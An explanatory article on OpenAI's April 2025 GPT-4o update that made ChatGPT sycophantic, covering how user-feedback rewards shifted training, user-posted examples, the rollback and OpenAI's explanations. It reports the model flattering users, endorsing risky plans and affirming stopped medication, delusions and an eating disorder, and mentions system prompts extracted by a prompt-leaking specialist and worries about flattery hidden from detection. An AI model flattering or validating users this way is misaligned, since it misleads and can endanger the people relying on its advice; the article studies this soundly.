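# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and training on users' thumbs-up ratings

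## What is sycophancy, and how is a model like GPT-4o trained and updated?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. OpenAI launched it in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version in ChatGPT with a new one, the April update. It flattered users and endorsed some harmful choices, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation. OpenAI traced the change partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

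Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job and put her savings into a café. She expects 200 customers a day to spend $4 each, calculates that this will bring in $8,000 a day, and asks for an opinion. A candid answer would point out that the correct total is $800, that her budget for rent and wages is therefore based on the wrong figure, and that she should redo it before she resigns. A sycophantic answer would call the plan brilliant, agree that $8,000 a day leaves a comfortable margin, and urge her to trust her instincts and resign.

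### The forms it takes

A sycophantic answer may accept an incorrect sum, praise a weak plan or encourage a risky step. These faults often occur together, but researchers define and measure them separately.

Sycophancy about facts is the easiest kind to define. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) uses the term "informational sycophancy" for agreement with claims that evidence can disprove, and "cognitive sycophancy" for uncritical agreement with opinions and judgements. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give a formal definition in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. If the user claims *c*, the true answer is *y\**, and the model answers *y*, then the agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* and *c* ≠ *y\**. They count only questions that the model gets right when the user makes no claim. Otherwise, a model that accepted a wrong answer because it could not subtract would be counted as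 sycophantic.

A model can inflate its praise without stating a false fact. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most inflated praise goes to what users have produced or decided, and less to the users themselves. One way to detect it is to keep the work the same and vary the user's opinion of it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked models for feedback on the same poem with no opinion attached, after "I really like the poem", and after "I really dislike the poem". They treated a model as more sycophantic the more its feedback shifted with the stated opinion.

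Before the April update, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published statement of how its models should behave, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in the 11 April edition. The section tells models to keep the factual content of an answer the same however the user phrases the question, and to be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise" when critiquing someone's work. Its example is a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. Both sample replies are warm about the poem, but one is unacceptable because it never mentions that the poem departs from the 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

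Validation of feelings and risky plans is harder to judge, since no calculation can settle whether someone should resign. *ELEPHANT* (2025) treats it as "social sycophancy" and uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in company. A model can protect a user's face too much by affirming misguided or harmful actions, or by holding back a correction, as an answer that cheerfully helped the café owner choose chairs would do. *Alignment Without Understanding* adds an "affective" form, in which the model mirrors or feeds an emotional state, for example by escalating indignation or affirming despair. Much of what OpenAI reported about the April update fits these descriptions. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" alongside flattery.

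Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether false agreement and praise can be changed separately in open models. They recorded each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on answers with and without each behaviour, and took the average difference between the two sets as a "direction" for that behaviour. Then they added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model was writing. In Qwen3-30B, adding the false-agreement direction made the model accept many more wrong claims but barely changed its praise or its agreement with correct claims. Adding the praise direction changed little besides praise. The pattern held in two smaller models. They conclude that training a model to stop endorsing errors would not necessarily stop it from flattering users. However, they tested mostly simple arithmetic and factual statements, and did not study emotional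 validation.

If the café owner's sum had been right, a model that confirmed it would have been accurate, not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Its automated grader first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and then checks whether the model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. It counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, so a model cannot pass by challenging everything. The grader's verdicts matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 test items.

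*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it examined, across four kinds of writing task. Developers had tuned all five with human feedback, and the paper identified human preference judgements as a likely part of the cause. Sycophancy has persisted since the April 2025 update. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships.

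### Post-training

A model of this kind first learns from text in bulk, which gives it language and general knowledge but not the manners of an assistant. Post-training is the later stage that shapes its behaviour. OpenAI describes two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses that people or existing models have written. The second is reinforcement learning:

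1. The system gives the model a prompt, and the model writes responses to it.
2. One or more reward signals score the responses.
3. The training process adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

This procedure makes any trait that the higher-scoring answers tend to share more common, whether or not the engineers had it in mind. A model can therefore learn to agree with users without anyone writing that instruction.

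A program can check a sum, but scoring helpfulness or tone takes judgement, and people cannot read every answer that a model writes in training. Developers therefore often use a reward model to score the answers. As Papadatos and Freedman describe the method, developers collect people's preferences among sets of answers, fit a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. These predictions contain people's biases as well as the reward model's own errors.

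OpenAI uses several signals at once. It lists the questions it weighs in choosing them: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour after training depends both on which signals the company includes and on how heavily each one counts. The company has not given the weights or the formula. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

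$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Each *r* is the score from one signal, and each *w* is that signal's weight. For the two answers to the café owner, one signal could score quality and another could predict whether the user will like the answer. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Quality | User liking | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
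| Sycophantic | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Training favours the candid answer with the first pair of weights and the flattering one with the second, although each answer's score on each signal stays the same. The ranking flips once the weight on quality drops below about 0.45. That weight can drop without anyone deciding to lower it, because adding a new signal leaves a smaller share of the total for the old ones. OpenAI believes that the changes in the April update, including the thumbs signal, weakened an older reward in roughly this way.

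However, a signal that gives nearly the same score to every answer cannot change the ranking much, even with a large weight. Papadatos and Freedman accounted for this when they subtracted a sycophancy score from the output of an existing reward model. They set the multiplier on the sycophancy score so that the penalty varied, on average, three-quarters as much as the original reward did from one answer to the next. They then had a model write up to 32 answers to each request and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic when the penalty was included.

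### Four kinds of evidence about what people like

"Do users like it?" is a question that a company can put in several ways, and the answers are different kinds of data.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a user's optional rating of a single answer. The click alone doesn't include a reason, and the user usually hasn't seen another answer to compare. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

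Head-to-head preferences come from users who see two answers side by side and choose one. If the café owner reads both replies, she learns from the candid one that her sum is wrong and may then judge the flattering one differently. She could have given the flattering reply a thumbs-up in good faith if she had seen only that one.

Paid raters also compare answers, but usually to questions someone else asked. For Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, though they had no personal stake in the answer.

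Usage measures, such as whether a person comes back the next day, don't record anyone's judgement of an answer. People may return because the advice was good, because the conversation was pleasant or because they have homework due.

How strongly people's preferences favour agreement varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two responses, and with Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose among four. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, though the most common result in all three was a tie. The gap between datasets widened when the user had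 made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. None of the three datasets consists of thumbs clicks, so these results can't be assumed to apply to the signal that OpenAI added in April.

### Updates, instructions and checks

The name GPT-4o covered a series of models. On 2 May 2025 OpenAI said it had made five major updates since the launch, each with new post-training. Its engineers typically test many small adjustments one by one, combine them into a single model and then evaluate the result. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain six entries that could qualify as major updates, dated 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024 and 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025, and the company has not explained why the counts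 differ. The entries can be vague; in August 2024 OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not specify exactly how the responses differed. In January 2025 it announced, among other things, more enthusiastic use of emoji. Someone who used GPT-4o on 1 April 2025 and again on 26 April was using two different models, the March version and the April update. OpenAI retired the name from ChatGPT in February 2026.

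OpenAI can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. On 12 May 2025, for instance, it changed GPT-4o's system prompt so that requests for pictures would more reliably start the image tool.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI trains models to follow it, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI said that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" the document. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company acknowledged that training "can inadvertently teach" behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and wrote that it treats such cases as serious bugs.

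Before release, a candidate model goes through several checks, including safety tests and hands-on trials by staff. Most of the numerical results come from two of these checks, offline evaluations and A/B tests. An offline evaluation tests the model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company calls the results a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how useful the model is to users. An A/B test gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI lists thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the measures for this test. In April 2025, OpenAI therefore used thumbs feedback both to train the new model and to help decide whether it was ready for release.

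## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025?

### The release and the first complaints

OpenAI began sending the April update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That day Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X, "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's short release note, which BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reprinted, listed better judgement about when to save memories (details that ChatGPT keeps about a user from one conversation to the next), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" meant to make the model more proactive. It did not mention that OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 2 May OpenAI conceded that the note had too little information, and said it had not announced the update proactively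 because it expected a fairly subtle change.

Altman admitted to a problem on the day the rollout finished. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), a user wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it. Know Your Meme's *Memes About OpenAI's 'Sychophantic' ChatGPT Update Explained* quotes what appears to be the same reply: "yeah it glazes too much, will fix". "Glaze" is internet slang for flattering someone excessively. The word "lately" suggests the user had noticed the behavior for more than a day, and Know Your Meme notes that people had called GPT-4o too agreeable before the April update.

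Complaints multiplied over the weekend. Dozens of people posted fawning replies from the model on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. On X, a man's screenshot of GPT-4o flattering him even as he confronted it about its flattery drew over 18,000 likes. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that another user who raised the subject got the reply that noticing the problem showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most". Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes a third user, who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT congratulated them on saying "something deep as hell without flinching". OpenAI spent the two days watching usage data and user feedback, and says that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as the company had expected.

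### What people asked and what the model answered

In the most famous example, a Reddit user asked ChatGPT to assess a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift, and the model called it "genius". Willison, who named it his favourite example, quotes the line "you're not selling poop. You're selling a feeling". The model also praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. According to the post's title, ChatGPT recommended spending $30,000 on the idea.

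Two easily confused examples about stopping medication circulated at the same time. In the first, a user wrote that they had stopped their medication and been through a "spiritual awakening journey", and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on this case to the BBC (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). Neither Gerken nor CNN (2025), which quotes the message, says whether the person had in fact stopped.

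The second came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account often critical of AI. Its message added that the writer had left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT thanked the writer for their trust, praised their courage and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat (2025) presented this on 28 April as "an example prompt" and reported on 30 April that the user had been pretending. Other reports omit this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists it as a case in which "a user claimed" to have stopped medication and to be hearing signals, and AiNews also attributes the reply to a user who said such things. Readers of either could mistake a test for a real psychotic episode.

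In another test, a user pretending to have an eating disorder described the physical effects of hunger and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating them. ChatGPT wrote the affirmations, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg.

Other provocations were jokes. One X user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT told them the choice was not "wrong" but "just revealing". Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked in misspelled and ungrammatical English how high his IQ was. The model estimated 130 to 145, which it said would put him above at least 98% of people.

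For some of the most serious claims, press accounts give only the user's own description. @IndieQuickTake posted screenshots of a long exchange that the user said ended in an "open endorsement" of terrorism. Georgetown Law quotes another user who said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a "divine messenger from God".

So the messages about the toaster, IQ, radio signals and the eating disorder were all deliberate provocations, and VentureBeat calls the business plan a gag. Feigned messages are still a fair test of the model, because it would receive the same text from someone who meant it. But they aren't evidence that its replies reached anyone who was ill.

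Sincere users noticed the change too. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Fortune's AI reporter, Goldman (2025), wrote that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A Reddit user described a friend who had been asking ChatGPT about relationship trouble. The user wrote that ChatGPT used to be good at this but now confirmed every negative thought and told the friend to break up. The account is second-hand, but it describes a common use of ChatGPT and advice that someone might follow.

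These examples don't show how often the model gave bad replies. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had posted a bad reply, there would have been 5,000 posts. A few dozen posts on one forum could come from a common fault that very few users reported, or a rare one that nearly all affected users reported. People post the replies that startle them and leave out the sensible ones. A screenshot may also omit the earlier conversation, saved memories and custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes for ChatGPT), any of which can change an answer. The best evidence that the change was general is OpenAI's statement that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", but the company gave no figure.

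Asking the model did not help either. When BGR's writer asked GPT-4o about the complaints after the weekend, its first reply was a denial. He had it search the web, where it found the weekend's posts, and when he asked again it agreed that sycophancy was a real problem. A model inclined to agree with its user could have given the second answer whether or not it was true.

### The system-prompt change on Sunday night

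Late on Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of it were very good. He promised some fixes that day and others during the week. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, called this a "first fix" and wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an "antidote".

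OpenAI had not published either prompt, so Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had saved them. An X user known as Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in tricking models into revealing their hidden instructions, had both. Willison put the two side by side to show what had changed:

| | At launch | After the Sunday change |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Adapt to the user's tone and preferences; "Try to match the user's vibe" | "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" |
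| Praise | Not mentioned in this passage | "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" |
| Aim | A natural conversation, with "genuine curiosity" | Professionalism and "grounded honesty" |

The "vibe" sentence in the old prompt cannot by itself explain why the flattery grew in late April, because a copy of the prompt dated 27 March 2025 already contains it. Willison at first described the old wording as the prompt "that caused the sycophancy". This seemed plausible, since a model told to match the user's mood would presumably share an inventor's delight or a spouse's anger. He later added a correction, saying that OpenAI had confirmed the sentence was not the cause and that other observers had reported it was much older than the update. The sentence may still have made matters worse once the model had changed.

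A prompt change is a limited fix because a model's answer depends on both the text it is given and its weights, the numbers set by training. Editing the prompt changes only the text, which is why OpenAI could do it overnight. Whatever tendency to please the model has learned remains in the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, Shopify's chief technology officer and a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, its maker can't simply switch the behaviour off with a prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

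In the café owner's case, an instruction to avoid ungrounded flattery could well stop the model from calling her plan brilliant. But whether it also checks her multiplication and tells her that the answer changes her decision depends much more on what training has rewarded. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, similarly said on Reddit after the rollback that system prompts can influence tone and help a model follow policy, but are too blunt to make it reliably good at something like disagreeing gracefully.

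Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that instructions against sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". He had no test of the April update to support this. If he was right, a fix could reduce embarrassing screenshots but leave bad advice in place, so fewer complaints would be weak evidence that the fix had worked.

It is unclear how much the Sunday change helped, because neither OpenAI nor McLaughlin gave a measurement. OpenAI later wrote that the change was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", while McLaughlin claimed only that the model should be "slightly better". VentureBeat dates the @AISafetyMemes post about radio signals to Monday 28 April, the day after the new prompt went out. The model may have given that reply after the change, or the account may have obtained it earlier.

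### The rollback and OpenAI's two explanations

On Monday 28 April OpenAI started to replace the April update with what it called the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback, which changed the weights as well as the instructions, took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. On Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone was on the older version by late Tuesday.

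On these dates, a free user who received the update on Friday and lost it on Monday night had it for about three days. A subscriber who was among the first to receive it and the last to lose it had it for about five. Probably fewer than 500 million people used the April update, because that figure counts everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, including people who did not open it on those days and people who had chosen one of the other six models VentureBeat lists.

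OpenAI first explained the problem in a short post late on 29 April. The company called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to let users choose from several default personalities and correct the model's behaviour in real time, and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave by default. Willison found the post "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had put it on its news site at all.

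The second post, on Friday 2 May, was much longer. In it, OpenAI gave the dates of the rollout and the rollback, named the thumbs signal among the likely causes, and admitted that launching the update despite some testers' doubts had been "the wrong call". OpenAI also said that far more people than a year earlier were asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus for the company. Willison, who had criticised the first post, was "delighted" with this one and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

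Over these five days OpenAI publicly described the fault in increasingly serious terms. On Sunday Altman called the personality annoying. AiNews pointed out that he had not addressed the screenshots about delusions and medication. In its Tuesday post OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could "cause distress", and in its Friday post it listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns. People had already raised the same concerns by Monday in the examples they posted on Reddit and X.

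### How people reacted

Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said the update plainly broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He objected before the rollback, when the cause was still unclear, but his criticism did not depend on the cause.

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman, wrote that companies order their models to please people "at all costs" and give them no private space to work out how to be both honest and polite. He called the result "inevitable" when a company shapes a model's personality with A/B tests, and said that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reposted the Reddit complaint about the friend's relationship and warned that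 people talked too little about "manipulation risks".

Shear offered no measurements, and one bad update does not show that such updates are inevitable. But researchers agreed with him that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that "all current models display some degree of sycophantic behavior". Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford doubted that a quick fix would be enough, and told Goldman that solving the problem would require substantial changes in how developers train models. Both treated sycophancy as a matter of degree, which suggests that the April update made an existing tendency more obvious and that withdrawing it would reduce the tendency without removing it.

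The flattery may have done less damage because it was so obvious. Carro noted that people lose trust in a chatbot when its flattery is too obvious, and one X user's non-technical sister was already finding ChatGPT hard to trust. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the update caused an outcry only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to flatter in ways that users would not detect. Gerd Gigerenzer, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, told CNN that accepting flattery can create "a wrong picture of one's own intelligence" and stop people learning. He suggested that users ask the chatbot to challenge what they have said.

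Some people on OpenAI's own forum rejected the company's account. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion of the 29 April post, one user called the flattery "manipulation" and suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to flatter people so that they would keep talking for longer. Jang said on Reddit that the behaviour had not been intentional, and no document from the period contradicts her. Users' lack of information added to the suspicion. The same user complained that there was no clear account of how the model changed from day to day, and that a post on Twitter was not enough.

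Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy", and Jang said that some had appreciated the model's outgoing, emoji-rich manner, especially for brainstorming and design. The complaints on X and Reddit therefore don't show what users as a whole thought, just as the screenshots don't show how the model typically answered. When a user asked for the old personality back, Altman replied that OpenAI would eventually need to "offer multiple options". A choice of personalities would suit people who disagree about emoji, but it would do less for someone who has stopped taking medication and would choose the version that praises that decision.

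## What did OpenAI say went wrong, and what has reporting added?

OpenAI gave two different explanations for the April update. On 29 April it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it said that several changes had together weakened an older reward signal. Later in 2025, The New York Times reported that staff had found that training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had long trained GPT-4o on users' choices between answers.

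### The two posts side by side

On 29 April OpenAI stated its cause as fact. On 2 May OpenAI named a different one and hedged it.

| | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the update | A default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective" | Better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others" |
| Suspected cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal |
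| Thumbs clicks | One of the user signals that teach models to apply the Model Spec | An additional reward signal in this update |
| Memory | No mention | Made sycophancy worse "in some cases" |
| Confidence | No hedges | "Early assessment", "may have played a part", "likely" |
| Change to training | More weight on long-term satisfaction; refined training techniques | None announced |

OpenAI's April explanation is about timing. Users click thumbs-up soon after reading an answer, so the click reflects how the answer felt before they know how the advice turned out. The café owner could approve of ChatGPT's praise in April and regret it in July. OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" but did not say how it would measure this. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch the café owner's regret, but it would not detect a problem with inflated praise that a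 poet goes on enjoying for years.

By 2 May, OpenAI's explanation focused on the balance between rewards and no longer mentioned short-term feedback. OpenAI believed the changes had "in aggregate" weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. If the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something in GPT-4o's training was presumably already pushing towards it before April, but OpenAI did not say what.

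OpenAI also stopped blaming the system prompt. McLaughlin had blamed the launch version on 28 April, but on 2 May OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as something it had edited to limit the damage quickly.

### Changes that looked harmless one by one

OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually" and that the trouble may have come from combining them. A weighted sum of rewards can behave this way. In the invented café example, the candid answer outscores the flattering one as long as quality has more than about 0.45 of the total weight. If quality starts at 0.60 and each of three changes shifts 0.06 from quality to user liking, any one change leaves the candid answer ahead, but all three together reduce quality's weight to 0.42, and the flattering answer scores higher.

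| Changes made | Weight on quality | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Any one | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Any two | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.42 | −0.04 |

An engineer who tried each change alone would see the candid answer win every time. Only the model with all three would prefer flattery.

The real changes fit this picture less neatly, because only the thumbs signal is itself a reward, and OpenAI did not explain how memory or fresher data could weaken one. One guess is that fresher data changed the mix of questions in training. If more of them were chatty, and the primary reward signal gave every answer to those much the same score, the other signals would more often have determined which answer scored highest. Another guess is that better use of memory helped the model work out what a particular user wanted to hear.

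A bigger problem with the phrase "looked beneficial individually" is that OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, as it admitted in the same post. A single change could therefore have made the model more flattering and still have looked beneficial, especially if users enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI's statement means that each change did well on the measures the company was tracking, but one change, such as the thumbs signal, could still have been enough to make the model sycophantic.

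OpenAI was most cautious about memory. It had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". Willison, who had already been suspicious of the memory feature, concluded from the post that it might be part of the problem but was not definitively the cause. OpenAI's two observations are compatible, because someone who had confided in ChatGPT for months would give the model far more to echo than a new user would, and an average over all users could hide the difference. OpenAI did not say whether it had compared long-term users with new ones.

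### What staff told The New York Times

The fullest account from inside the company is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times in November. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

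Engineers had built many slightly different versions of the update to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. Staff called the version they released HH. On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised "war room" at the company's San Francisco offices. They reviewed how HH had been made and, according to the Times, found that the problem came from putting too much weight in training on ChatGPT exchanges that users liked.

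The Times explanation is simpler and firmer than the one OpenAI published on 2 May. The two may describe the same fault, since giving more weight to what users like leaves less for the primary reward signal. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not list memory or fresher data among the causes, and they do not describe how the teams tested their conclusion. Their account may be firmer because further analysis removed the doubt, or because they condensed a longer explanation. It is also not fully independent of OpenAI's account, since the people who could examine HH's training worked for OpenAI.

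The Times also reported that HH beat a handful of other candidates in A/B tests partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's May post treats the A/B test as a check that failed to reveal the problem, not as a cause. But releasing the version users like best, out of several, also selects for whatever users like. If one candidate flattered more than the rest, this step could have favoured it even if the thumbs signal had counted for little in training.

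The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, published in February 2026, goes further than that finding, saying the Times investigation suggests that OpenAI "systematically optimized ChatGPT for maximum user retention". The Times reported that return rates had become an important measure by April 2025 and that they counted in HH's favour, but it did not report that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People also come back to a flatterer, so a high return rate could reflect either usefulness or flattery. However, using return rates to choose a version is different from setting out to flatter users, which Jang had denied.

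### Training on head-to-head choices

The Wall Street Journal's December 2025 article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* suggests where the earlier pressure towards flattery may have come from. The blogger ziyunli quotes its main passages on GPT-4o. According to the Journal, the model was popular with users largely because OpenAI had trained it on their choices between competing responses. ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. People involved in the training said staff called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

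The Journal reported that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning, but people liked them more. That need not mean the models were flattering people, who may also prefer shorter, clearer or friendlier answers, which would not raise a science score. But a company that tracked only science scores would miss both the benefit and the harm of this training.

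GPT-4o's popularity then led engineers to keep relying on user signals in the post-training of later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The quoted passages do not include when the warnings were given, who gave them or what they meant by "unsafe". The warnings were about a training method and were separate from the doubts that testers later raised about HH itself.

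The Decoder also reports that OpenAI used millions of head-to-head comparisons to train updates to GPT-4o, but it draws on the Journal's reporting and so does not independently confirm it. The Journal's claim rests on unnamed people who had worked on the training. OpenAI's posts are consistent with the claim, but they do not mention LUPO, and they mention side-by-side preferences only as something the company measures in A/B tests.

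The passages that ziyunli quotes do not mention the April update. If engineers kept using head-to-head choices in later updates, as the Journal reports, the April update probably used them too, with the thumbs signal added. It is unclear how the head-to-head choices fit into OpenAI's May explanation.

Head-to-head choices may have been part of the primary reward signal. A user who sees a candid answer beside a flattering one is more likely to notice the flattery, so these choices could have restrained sycophancy more than thumbs clicks did. There is little evidence for such restraint. In the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, users of Chatbot Arena, who also choose between two answers, leaned towards the more agreeable one. The staff warnings are also evidence against it.

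The other possibility is that the primary reward signal came from another source, such as paid raters or an automated check against the Model Spec, and had been limiting what GPT-4o learned from users' choices. In that case, the thumbs signal would have added to an existing pressure toward sycophancy. This fits the Journal's account better and would explain what the primary reward signal had been holding in check. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either version.

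The Times phrase "exchanges that users liked" is also ambiguous. It could refer to answers that received a thumbs-up, answers that won a head-to-head comparison, or both.

### Was the thumbs signal new?

In its April post, OpenAI described training on thumbs clicks in the present tense, as one of the ways "we also teach our models" to apply the Model Spec, which suggests it had been doing so for some time. But in its May post it implied that the practice was new, writing that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" built from the clicks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to mean that the company had used thumbs data in an additional reward for the first time, and found it interesting. Willison read it the same way and was surprised, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years.

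Both posts can be accurate. OpenAI could have used thumbs clicks earlier without turning them into a reward, for instance to choose good answers for supervised fine-tuning or to find bad ones to study. Or an earlier reward may already have used some thumbs data, since the "additional" reward in the April update was not necessarily the first. Lowe and Willison's reading is more natural, because OpenAI offered the signal as an example of what had changed.

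OpenAI had probably not used the thumbs signal before the April update, but it had already been training on users' approval. The Times counts the March version among the sycophantic ones, and Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates. A reward first used in April cannot explain flattery in March, though it may explain why the flattery became so much more blatant.

On this reading, the accounts mostly fit together. OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on what users preferred, and some other reward limited the resulting flattery. In April it added the thumbs signal along with changes to memory and data, the limiting reward lost influence, and the flattery became obvious. The Journal reported the early part of this sequence, OpenAI described the later part, and the Times stated plainly which factor mattered most. Nobody has published evidence connecting the accounts, and they still disagree on whether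 memory and fresher data played any part.

### How outsiders read the posts

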